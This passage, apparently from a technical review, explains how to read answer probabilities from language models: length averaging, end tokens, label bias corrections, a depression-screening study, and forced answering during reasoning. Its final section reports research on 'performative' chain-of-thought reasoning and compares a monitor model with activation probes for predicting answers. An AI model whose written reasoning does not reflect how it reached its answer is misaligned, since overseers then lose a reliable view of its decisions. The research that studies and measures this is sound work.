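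The researcher must also decide which tokens extend an answer. After "1", another digit clearly extends it. A decimal point may or may not, since "1." could be the end of a sentence or the start of 1.5. Words produce more doubtful cases. "No" is probably the complete answer when a comma follows it, but not when "one" does.

### Why an average per token is not a probability

Researchers often handle answers of different lengths in another way. A string's probability can only fall or stay the same as the string gets longer. To offset this, they average the log-probabilities of the tokens. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is equivalent to scoring it by

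(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains small language models on the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, some with correct answers and some with fabricated ones, and measures the models' confidence in each answer. Version 1.0.0 used a per-token average so that one-digit and two-digit answers could be compared. Version 2.0.0 dropped it because, according to its manual, such an average "is not the probability of any event".

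In the example above, if stopping counts as one more token, the answer 1 has token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and an average score of 0.35. The answers 12 and 2 score 0.78 and 0.63. A reply can be only one of these complete answers, so their probabilities can't add up to more than one, but these scores add up to 1.76.

The average can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the first token of a four-token name has a probability of 0.01 and the other three are certain to follow. The model writes that name 1% of the time, but the three certain tokens raise its average score to 0.32. A one-token answer that the model writes 20% of the time scores 0.20.

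Version 2.0.0 instead computes the probability of a space followed by the number and a newline. The newline marks the end of the answer, so 2 and 20 are separate events and the score needs no adjustment for length. The software then renormalises over the candidates from 2 to 36. Marques and colleagues keep the average only as a measure of surprise, because it has the same unit as the training loss. They advise against citing the old version's numbers in new work.

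Averages can still be good for choosing an answer, although they don't measure how likely the model is to give it. Holtzman and colleagues found that averaging raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. They suggest that averaging helps because models assign a little probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, which penalises long answers, and because length may also be a rough guide to how rare a string is in general. If the second explanation is right, the average works for much the same reason as their ratio.

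An end marker doesn't solve the problem of synonyms. It gives the correct probability that the model writes "Whirlpool bath" and stops, but that probability is still low if the model is more likely to write "Bathtub".

### Requiring one particular ending

After giving an answer, a model may write a newline, a full stop or a special token that closes its turn, or it may continue with "because". If the researcher accepts only one of these as the end of the answer, the measured probability leaves out cases where the model gives the same answer but follows it with something else.

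Suppose that the model in the table always closes its turn after a complete 1 or 2. After 12, it closes its turn half the time and adds an explanation the other half. A readout that requires the end-of-turn token gives 0.12 to 1, 0.24 to 12 and 0.40 to 2. The answer 2 now has the highest probability, although the model's most common answer is still 12. Renormalising doesn't correct this, because the missing 0.24 all came from 12. It would work only if the end-of-turn token were equally likely after every answer.

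The toolkit reduces this risk by training its models on answers that end in the same newline it checks for. However, it also measures the original model before training, and that model may tend to follow a sum with a comma or a full stop. Part of the change between the two measurements could then come from the model learning to add the newline.

Montero-Porras and colleagues took a stricter approach for models that write numbers digit by digit. They counted a single-digit answer only if the next token ended the reply, but their formula for two-digit answers has no such condition. If a model added a full stop after its answer, "15" would still count in full but "0" would not count at all. This could understate how far a pre-filled suggestion of 0 moved the model. The problem should be uncommon, because the instructions asked for the choice alone.

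Accepting any token that can't extend the answer is usually safer. Lin, whose depression study asked some models for a total score between 0 and 24, intended to multiply each number's probability by the probability that the next token is not a digit. A newline, a full stop or an explanation can then all mark the end of the number. But this method requires the probabilities of all ten digits, and an interface that returns only the five most probable tokens may omit some of them. Subtracting only the visible digits' probabilities from 1 gives an upper limit on the probability that the number has ended.

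Lin's results also suggest that the finer details of the rule can be unimportant. The original code applied the factor only to numbers that begin a longer candidate, such as 1 and 2. It left out 3, for example, because 30 was not a possible total. Lin rescored 500 totals, from four models and 25 participants, with the rule applied to every number. The expected total changed by at most 0.008 points, and no screening decision changed. Running the same prompts again in different batches moved one total by 0.68 points and changed one decision.

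This is good evidence that models asked for a number up to 24 hardly ever write 35, but it doesn't show that a readout can ignore endings, because both versions of the code corrected 1 and 2, where the overlap is greatest. Two of the four models showed no change to four decimal places, probably because their vocabularies have single tokens for two-digit numbers.

### The space after "Answer:"

Many multiple-choice prompts end with "Answer:", and the model's reply would normally begin with a space and a letter. The researcher can end the prompt at the colon and look up the token that combines the space and the letter, or include the space in the prompt and look up the token for the letter alone. The finished text looks the same either way, but in Llama 3.1 "D" alone is token 35 and "D" with a space before it is token 423.

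*Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that published studies and evaluation programs are divided between the two conventions, and compares them on 15 models. The joined token gave higher accuracy on MMLU for every model, and the difference was statistically significant for all but two. The paper also compares calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, the researchers sort the answers into ten groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

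| Model | Accuracy, separate space | Accuracy, joined space | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17% | 60.28% | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 3.91 | 4.87 |

Joining the space moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had led all 15 models with the separate space. The largest effect was on HellaSwag, where Qwen's accuracy rose by more than 11 percentage points. On MMLU, no model gained more than about two and a half points. Calibration improved for most models but not all, as the last row shows.

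With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B still gained 1.9 points of accuracy, even though the examples used the same convention as the final question. When the model reasoned before answering, the accuracy gain fell to half a point and was no longer significant, but the calibration error still dropped from 6.36 to 3.75. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels instead of letters, the two conventions gave identical results, because Llama's tokeniser always separates a space from a digit.

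The likely explanation is that tokenisers normally attach a space to the letter or word after it, so the model has seen the joined token after "Answer:" many times in training, and a lone space followed by a bare letter much less often. *Mind the Gap* recommends the joined form, and its results support this for letters, at least in open models of up to 72 billion parameters.

Adding up the probabilities of the answer with and without a leading space, as Lin did, works if the prompt stops at the colon. It can't fully correct for a prompt that already ends in a space, because the model has computed all its probabilities from that unusual ending. A researcher can avoid this by tokenising the prompt and a sample answer together, then ending the prompt where the tokeniser puts the boundary between them.

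## How labels, order and answer cues shift the probability

A readout taken at the right position and counting the right strings can still depend on how the researcher labelled the options. Many models give some answer letters a higher probability than others, regardless of the text next to them. This label bias raises the probability of whichever answer has the favoured letter.

Suppose a prompt offers "A. Yes" and "B. No", and the measured probability of yes is 0.70. The researcher then swaps the options, so that A means no and B means yes, and the probability of yes drops to 0.50. The question hasn't changed, so at least one of the two measurements misrepresents the model's judgement.

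### Separating content from label

The simplest model of this adds two influences on the log-odds scale. Let c be the log-odds of yes that the content of the question would produce on its own, and let b be the model's preference for A over B. Then

log-odds of yes when yes is A = c + b

log-odds of yes when yes is B = c − b

The content part, c, is the average of the two readings in log-odds, and the label part, b, is half the difference between them. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.50 have log-odds of 0.85 and 0, so c and b are both 0.42. Converted back to a probability, the content part is about 0.60. If the content favoured neither answer, the label part alone would still give the answer labelled A a probability of about 0.60.

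The same bias in log-odds shifts a probability near 0.50 much more than one near 0 or 1. Adding 0.42 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.60, but raises 0.99 only to 0.993. Label bias therefore matters most when the model has little information or the question has no clear answer.

The scale also matters when the researcher combines the two readings. For readings of 0.70 and 0.50, averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds both give 0.60. But for readings of 0.99 and 0.50, averaging the probabilities gives 0.75, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.91.

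### When the two parts do not add

Two readings aren't enough to test the assumption behind these equations, because some c and b will fit any pair of numbers. If the readout instead blends a tendency to pick A regardless of content with a tendency to answer the question, the probabilities add, rather than the log-odds. Under this model, readings of 0.70 and 0.50 would imply a weight of 20% on picking A and a content part of 0.625, close to the earlier 0.60. Readings of 0.99 and 0.50 would imply a content part of 0.98 rather than 0.91. The choice of model hardly matters when swapping the labels barely moves the score, but when the swap moves it a lot, the corrected number depends heavily on an untested assumption.

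There is also a confusion between label and position. A normally comes first in the list, so the swap moves "Yes" from first place to second as well as from A to B. To separate the two, the researcher can also write lists that begin with B. With t for the preference for the letter A and s for the preference for first place, the four arrangements are:

| Label of yes | Place of yes | Log-odds of yes |
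|---|---|---|
| A | first | c + t + s |
| A | second | c + t − s |
| B | first | c − t + s |
| B | second | c − t − s |

If the effects of letter and position simply add, the top and bottom rows average to c, and so do the two middle rows. A clear difference between these averages means that the effects don't simply add. The test takes only four runs of the model, but a list that begins with B is odd and may itself affect the answer.

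Reordering the options can also change what the question means. "None of the above" makes little sense as the first option, and a scale that runs from "nearly every day" down to "not at all" may make frequent symptoms seem normal. The part of the probability that reflects the content then differs between orders, and averaging over them can't recover a single value that holds for all of them.

### How strong a letter preference can be

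Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment on MMLU, they moved every right answer to the same letter and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
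| Falcon-40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA-30B scored 27 points higher when the right answers were at A than when they were at D, while Falcon-40B Instruct scored 31 points lower. The researchers found no consistent preference across models, even within one family. OpenAI did not release probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the researchers scored the first token it generated. Label bias therefore affects the answers a model writes as well as their probabilities.

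GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias toward certain answer options on MMLU came mostly from the options' letters rather than their positions. Zheng and colleagues measured how often the model was right when the correct answer was at each letter, then took the standard deviation of these rates. It was 5.5 points with the letters in their usual order and 5.1 when they were shuffled, so that B or D could come first. It fell to 1.0 when the researchers removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option.

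The evidence for other models is more mixed. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still strongly preferred certain positions after the letters were removed. Llama 2 70B became slightly more uneven without letters on two of the three tests, perhaps because its letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, so it isn't a good general remedy. It also required scoring the open models by the average probability per token of each option's text, which brings back the problems with length and wording. Simple changes to the prompt did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The standard deviation was 3.8 points with digits as labels, 8.1 with letters in brackets, 4.5 when the model reasoned first, and 6.1 when the prompt included a statement that the options were in random order.

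### Estimating the preference from reordered options

PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, extends the label swap to any number of options. It assumes that

P(label i) ∝ prior(i) × content(option beside label i)

where "prior" is the model's preference for the label, including any preference for its position. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum of a label part and a content part. The researcher then rotates the options, so that with n options each one stands beside each label once. Over the full rotation, every label receives the same total contribution from the content, and any remaining difference between labels is the prior:

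prior(i) ∝ exp( average of log P(label i) over the n rotations )

The corrected score divides the observed probability by this prior and rescales:

content(option i) ∝ P(label i) / prior(i)

Rotating every question would multiply the number of model runs by n. PriDe rotates only a small share, for example 5%, averages the priors estimated from those questions and applies the average to the rest. With the bias from the yes-or-no example, the prior is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. If yes is labelled A in a new question and has a measured probability of 0.55, the correction lowers it to 0.44 and the model's choice changes to no.

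PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, and more of the changes turned a wrong answer into a right one than the reverse. The estimated priors were stable whether the researchers used 2% or 20% of the questions.

However, the shortcut assumes that the preference is the same from question to question. A prior estimated on one subject worked fairly well on others, but accuracy fell slightly when the researchers applied a prior from MMLU's science or humanities questions to ARC, the school science test. The preference also depends on the prompt. LLaMA-30B tended to avoid C when the prompt had no worked examples and to favour it when the prompt had five. A prior measured with one prompt may therefore worsen the bias with another.

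The usual alternative is to average each option's probability over several orders. Zheng and colleagues found that this flattened the distributions and changed even some confident answers. They compare averaging to combining the opinions of several experts, but some of the flattening comes from the arithmetic, since the plain average of 0.99 and 0.50 is about 0.75.

Dividing by the prior removes one influence on the measured probability. The result still depends on the wording, on where the researcher reads the probability, and on everything else that stays the same when the options rotate, so Zheng and colleagues' description of it as the model's "true belief about the option content" is too strong. Higher accuracy is good evidence that the removed part was noise, but it doesn't show that the rest is a stable judgement.

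### Estimating it from an empty question

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes an older correction that doesn't involve reordering. The paper studied GPT-2 and GPT-3, which performed tasks by continuing a few worked examples. One prompt contained a negative film review and a positive one, each followed by its label, and then a new review to label. When the researchers replaced the new review with "N/A", GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although there was no review to judge.

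Much of this bias came from the examples in the prompt. After three positive examples and then a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. Reversing the order of two examples reduced its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. GPT-3 also favoured common words. In a test with equal numbers of articles on 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

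score(y) = P(y | real input) / P(y | "N/A")

Zhao and colleagues divide each label's probability by the probability that label gets when the input is "N/A", here 0.618 for positive and 0.382 for negative. A review that scores 0.60 positive and 0.40 negative then gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative. In log-odds, this subtracts the bias measured on "N/A". Holtzman and colleagues use much the same division to correct for common phrases, but Zhao and colleagues keep the worked examples in the prompt when they measure the bias.

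Some evidence suggests that the bias is a simple shift. For one prompt that produced too many positive labels, raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.68 was enough to reach 94% accuracy. The correction helped most where the original results were poor. The largest GPT-3's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics without examples, but fell slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%, on film reviews with eight examples.

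The corrected scores are good for choosing a label, but researchers should be careful about reporting them as probabilities. The published formula applies a softmax to the ratios. For the film-review prompt, this would turn a raw probability of 0.99 for positive into 0.83, whereas rescaling the ratios to sum to 1 would give 0.98. Zhao and colleagues say their kind of calibration differs from matching a model's confidence to its accuracy.

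### Choosing something with no content

Contextual calibration depends on finding an input that really is neutral. Zhao and colleagues tried several:

| Empty input | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |
| Average of "N/A", a mask marker and the empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| Empty string | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
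| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |

Every choice of input improved on the uncorrected model, but the best and worst differed by about ten points on film reviews and nine on news. The input "abc" was among the better ones for one task and the worst for the other. Zhao and colleagues used the three-way average in all their experiments because it did best on news topics, so choosing it required some labelled data.

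On other tasks, "N/A" isn't neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a test where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If both are "N/A", they match perfectly, so the model tends to say yes. Subtracting this tendency adds a bias that the real questions didn't have. A later variant that fills the gaps with random words also failed on this test.

A researcher may try to measure a model's bias towards "Yes" or "No" by asking whether a statement is true, with "N/A" in place of the statement. "No" is a sensible reply to that prompt, so correcting for it as bias would push the answer for every real statement towards "Yes". Swapping the labels avoids this problem because it keeps the real statement in the prompt.

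The wording of the answer cue can also shift the probability, but there is little evidence on the effect of cues alone. Zhao and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats for classifying film reviews, including question-and-answer layouts, conversations and imitation web pages. Accuracy varied considerably between formats, and calibration reduced the variation but didn't remove it. But the formats changed the cue, the layout and sometimes the label names together, so we can't tell from the results how much it matters whether the cue is "Sentiment:" or "Answer:".

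### Surveys have no answer key

A survey has no right answers, so a model's preference for option A looks like an opinion instead of eventually showing up as wrong answers, as it would on an exam. According to Wang and colleagues, a study of models' survey answers by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2023) showed that models lean towards options such as A. If a survey always puts "strongly agree" at A, a model with this preference will appear to agree, and reversing the scale will make it appear to disagree. A researcher who uses only one order can't distinguish this preference from a real attitude.

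In the depression study described earlier, Lin measured how much such choices matter when the answers lead to a decision about a person. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8) asks how often somebody has had each of eight symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 is the usual threshold for further assessment. Lin had the models fill in the questionnaire from the 189 interview transcripts and compared the results with the participants' own answers.

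A "rater" in this study is one model with one set of measurement choices. Lin combined the 11 models with five wordings of the instruction and two versions of the transcript, one with both speakers and one with only the participant. The models either rated the eight symptoms separately, using digits, letters or reversed letters, or gave a single total. Lin took either the expected value or the most likely answer. Each of the resulting 880 raters scored every interview.

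The 880 raters disagreed widely. Some flagged nobody and others flagged everybody, while 30.2% of the participants reached the threshold by their own answers. Half of the raters placed one participant, whose self-reported total was 5, above the threshold.

The earlier shares of variance (30.0% for the choice of model and 10.5% for stable differences between participants) come from the 330 raters that summed expected values. Another 15.8% came from the answer format affecting models differently, so a label correction measured on one model may not work for another. These percentages depend on which models a study includes. When Lin left out one developer's models at a time, model choice still explained more variance than participant differences, by a factor of 1.9 to 6.3.

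### Reversing the answer letters

In the normal letter format, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". The reversed format swapped these meanings. The interview and the symptom descriptions stayed the same, but the share of participants flagged moved by a median of 21 percentage points across the models, and by up to 85. The models were still answering, since the median answer mass was at least 0.89 for each.

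A small bias on each item can cause an effect of this size. Near the middle of the range, each extra point on the total led a rater to flag about 13 more people per 100. If a letter preference adds 0.2 points to the score for each of the eight symptoms, the total rises by 1.6 points and the rater flags about 21 more people per 100.

Reversing the letters also changed which participants were flagged. Lin had each rater select its 57 highest-scoring participants, to match the number who had screened positive on the questionnaire, and the reversal changed the decision for a median of 21% of participants. This can be consistent with the additive model of label bias, because a constant shift in log-odds changes the expected score most for people about whom the model is undecided, and so can change how participants rank. Lin reversed the order of the meanings but kept A at the top of the list,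 so the design can't separate the effect of an answer's letter from the effect of its position.

Ranking was better with digits than with letters. Lin measured it with the AUC, the chance that a rater gives a higher score to someone who screened positive than to someone who didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The median AUC was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters.

A few real questionnaires can correct some of these errors. Lin used self-reported results from 40 participants to select the raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 and reset each one's threshold so that it flagged about the right number of people. Accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. Resetting a threshold doesn't change how a rater ranks people, so raters can still disagree about the ranking.

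The main results held in 86 further interviews, which Lin analysed once with code fixed in advance. Model choice accounted for 26.2% of the variance and participants for 13.0%. Reversing the letters changed the share flagged by a median of 24 percentage points.

The models were small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. Larger models ranked participants better, so frontier models may well show smaller effects. The comparison standard was a self-report questionnaire, not a diagnosis. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so we don't know how much human raters would have disagreed. But the letter reversal result doesn't depend on a comparison standard, because a measurement of depression shouldn't change when only the labels do.

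### Checking a rater without the right answers

Lin also examined whether a researcher could identify a good rater without any questionnaire results. One common check is internal consistency, which is how closely a rater's eight symptom scores rise and fall together. Most raters scored very high, with a median of 0.91 out of 1, but the correlation between internal consistency and AUC across raters was only 0.02. A model can be consistent by basing all eight scores on one general impression of a person, whether or not that impression is right.

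Agreement across rewordings was a much better indicator of a rater's validity. Lin compared each rater's scores with those from the same model and answer format under the other four wordings. The correlation between this agreement and AUC was 0.71, and 0.67 in the new interviews.

Agreement across rewordings was less useful for choosing the best setup. For each model, Lin picked the setup with the highest agreement, and in the new interviews this beat the model's median setup in 9 of 11 cases. But it beat a sensible default, which used the questionnaire's own wording and digit answers, in only 5 of 11. Most of its advantage came from avoiding letter answers. Low agreement is a good warning sign, but a rater with high agreement may still not be measuring depression, since scores from these models tracked symptoms of post-traumatic stress about as closely as they tracked depression.

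### Answers inside a template

Researchers often ask for an answer in a fixed template so that software can extract it easily. A common template is JSON, a data format in which the answer might look like {"answer": "Paris"}. The model then has to produce the template correctly as well as the answer.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, tested how answer formats hold up when a model deteriorates. They took eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and damaged them by increasing amounts, for example by adding noise to their weights or removing layers. In one format they compared the probabilities of the candidate answers. In the others the model wrote the bare answer, a JSON object, or the answer twice with a comma between. For each format they estimated how fast accuracy above chance decayed as the damage increased:

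| Format | Decay rate, template must be correct | Decay rate, answer only has to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 1 | 1 |
| Bare answer | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| JSON | 2.5 | 1.64 |
| Answer written twice | 8 | 1.93 |

Most of the templates' extra fragility disappears when any reply that contains the right answer counts as correct. Of the questions a damaged model got wrong when it had to write the answer twice, it got a median of 69% right when it gave only the bare answer. The reverse happened in only 1 to 4% of cases. The 69% figure comes from an exploratory analysis and applies to the repeated answer, not to JSON, which was less fragile. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations for why repetition is so much harder than JSON, and none accounted for the difference.

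These results show that a model's score can drop sharply when it has to answer in a template, even though it can still give the answer. A researcher who edits or compresses a model and then reads its answers in JSON could easily mistake a formatting failure for lost knowledge. The results don't show how much a template shifts the answer probabilities of an intact model, because damaging a model is a drastic test and the written formats were scored from text.

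A template can also lead a model to misinterpret the task. In early tests, Wang and Bagci told models to "write the number twice" after an addition problem, and some models wrote two different numbers, such as "28, 75", apparently repeating part of the sum. The researchers had to reword the instruction. Prefilling the opening of the template would prevent some formatting errors, but it wouldn't correct this kind of misunderstanding.

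The damaged models also shifted towards common answers. When they chose wrongly among four candidates, they picked the most common of the three wrong ones 48 to 62% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and their yes-or-no answers shifted towards the more common answer. The additive model predicts this, because once the content part weakens, even a modest preference for a particular string can decide the answer.

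## What happens when reasoning is stopped to read an answer

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it replies. Researchers often want to know which answer it favours partway through, either to find out when it decides or to avoid generating reasoning that no longer matters. They usually use forced answering, which means cutting the reasoning at a chosen point, making the model answer at once, and reading the probabilities of the candidate answers. These probabilities describe the model's answer when interrupted. The model might have reached a different answer if it had continued, and some models don't treat the interruption as the end of their reasoning.

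### How forced answering works

The researcher lets the model finish reasoning and saves the text, called the reasoning trace. The researcher then copies the question and the first part of the trace, say ten sentences, into a new prompt and adds an end-of-thinking token and an answer cue. The next token should be the answer, so the researcher reads the probabilities there. Repeating this with eleven sentences, twelve sentences and so on gives a curve of the answer probability over the course of the reasoning. Each reading uses a copy, so the saved trace stays the same.

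In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the start of a JSON object as the cue for DeepSeek-R1, ending at the quotation mark just before the answer letter. They chose the cues that most often made the models give a letter immediately. They then renormalised the probabilities over the four letters, counting a letter only if it was among the 20 most probable tokens.

The method is older than today's reasoning models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) called it early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and used it to test whether a chatbot's written reasoning influenced its answers. Their 175-billion-parameter model had no end-of-thinking token. They cut its reasoning after each sentence and added a user message asking for the single most likely answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school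 science, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

When reasoning changed the model's answer, the new answer was not necessarily better. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the model's accuracy rose by only about one percentage point when it reasoned, but cutting the reasoning short affected its answers more than on any other test except AQuA.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. The forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. But this average includes a task of choosing a software tool, in which the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, a typical trace had about three brief flips, where the forced answer changed and then changed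 back within a few sentences. Datta and colleagues treat these flips as noise and smooth them out, which is reasonable for finding the last lasting change. But because of these flips, a researcher who takes a single reading may record an answer that the model drops a sentence later.

How early the answer settles also depends on the task. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) measured how much of the reasoning a model needs before its answer stops changing. The most common share was close to zero for NQ, a set of factual questions, but around 80% for two sets of mathematics problems and nearly 90% for GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition. This suggests that models often decide early when they recall facts, but not when they do long calculations.

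### What the reading could be measuring

A researcher who asks what a model "thinks" halfway through its reasoning could mean the answer it would give if stopped now, the answers it would reach if it continued, or whatever its activations already encode about the answer. Forced answering measures the answer if stopped now. Estimating the eventual answers requires letting the model continue many times, and reading what the activations encode requires a probe.

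Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show why a model's chance of being right if it answers now can differ from its chance if it finishes reasoning. They imagine two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer. If the model has to answer now, it is right 75% of the time in one trace and 25% in the other. Stopping raises accuracy in the first trace and lowers it in the second, although both have the same forecast for the final answer.

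In their notation, π_t is the probability that an answer forced after step t is correct, and Φ_t is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the text up to step t. Averaged over everything the model might write next, Φ has to stay where it is:

E[Φ_{t+1} | text up to t] = Φ_t

Suppose the model has an 80% chance of finishing correctly from a given point in its reasoning. A good next sentence may raise that chance to 90% and a bad one may lower it to 60%, but the average over possible next sentences, weighted by how likely each is, must be 80%. If the average were 85%, the chance would already have been 85%.

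The probability of a correct forced answer doesn't have to obey this rule. A model that is multiplying two long numbers may give a wrong answer whenever somebody interrupts it before the last few lines, even if it had a 95% chance of finishing correctly all along. At the end of the trace, the forced answer and the final answer are the same, so

Φ_t − π_t = expected total change in π between step t and the end

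A forced-answer curve that predictably rises towards the correct answer is not an accurate forecast of how the reasoning will end. The rise may mean only that the model hadn't yet worked out the answer at the earlier stopping points.

### Easy questions and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace: forced answering, a probe trained on the model's activations, and a monitor. The monitor was a second language model (Gemini-2.5-Flash) that read the text so far and named the answer the first model was leaning towards. They tested the methods mainly on DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B, using 528 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and 157 from GPQA-Diamond.

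On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer often matched the model's final answer from the start of the trace, while the monitor did so only later. On GPQA, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers summarised this by measuring how differently the accuracy of two methods changed over the trace. A value near zero means that both improved at about the same rate.

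| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues infer that on easy questions the models are confident of their answer early and then write "performative" reasoning, which reads like deliberation but doesn't affect the result. They consider the reasoning on hard questions genuine. They also found that on MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation about half as often in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout (0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the others). But individual events of this kind didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work,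 adds in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that "performative" does not imply deception.

The agreement between probes and forced answers is good evidence that the answer was available early, but weaker evidence that the model had already settled on it. A forced answer at the start of the trace is the model's answer without reasoning, and on an easy question this will usually match the answer with reasoning because both are right. Even when the model could answer immediately, its reasoning may still be checking the answer, and the check could in principle change it.

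The monitor was also at a disadvantage because it was instructed not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference. On easy questions, it was bound to do worse at first than a method that could use the model's own knowledge, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is more convincing than the size of the gap on the easy ones.

What the activations appear to encode also depends on the type of probe. Boppana and colleagues' probe combined information from every token up to the cut and predicted DeepSeek-R1's final MMLU answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over positions in the trace. A simpler probe that used one token at a time reached only 32%. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* similarly used single-token probes on Gemma-3-27B to predict which of two answers was correct, and they stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of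 reasoning that averaged 260 tokens. A probe can therefore fail even when the information is present, and a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses what the probe reads.

Forced answering worked less well on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the forced answer became a worse predictor of the final answer in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model may rely too heavily on whatever it is working out when the trace is cut. For example, if it is checking option C, it might answer C without having chosen it.

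### When the model goes on reasoning

Inserting an end-of-thinking token makes the text look as though the model has finished reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models then behave as though they have finished. They studied early exit, which shortens a model's reasoning to save computation, and compared two methods of choosing where to stop. DEER gets a trial answer when the model writes "Wait" and stops if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds a threshold. DynaSoR prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops once the answers agree. At the chosen point, the researchers inserted the token and let the model write its reply.

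Sometimes the model went on reasoning in the reply and later produced a second end-of-thinking token. Koh and colleagues call this spurious termination. Averaged over five tests, the share of replies with a second token varied widely between models:

| Model | DEER | DynaSoR | No reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% | 0.0% |
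| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% | 60.3% |

Size can't be the only cause, because the two 14-billion-parameter models behaved very differently. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER on MATH, a set of 500 math problems, a second token never appeared when the model ended its reasoning naturally, rarely appeared when DEER removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, and appeared in about 40% of cases when DEER removed more than nine-tenths.

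The text before the second token also looked like reasoning. It contained nearly all the reply's uses of "Wait" and tended to be longer when DEER had removed more of the original reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (2026), another study of early exit, found that several models continued thinking in their replies after a very early cut. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, gave only a final answer when instructed to.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were paying too little attention to the inserted token. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. For every token of the reply, the researchers added a constant α to the score that determines the weight of the inserted token:

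new score = old score + α

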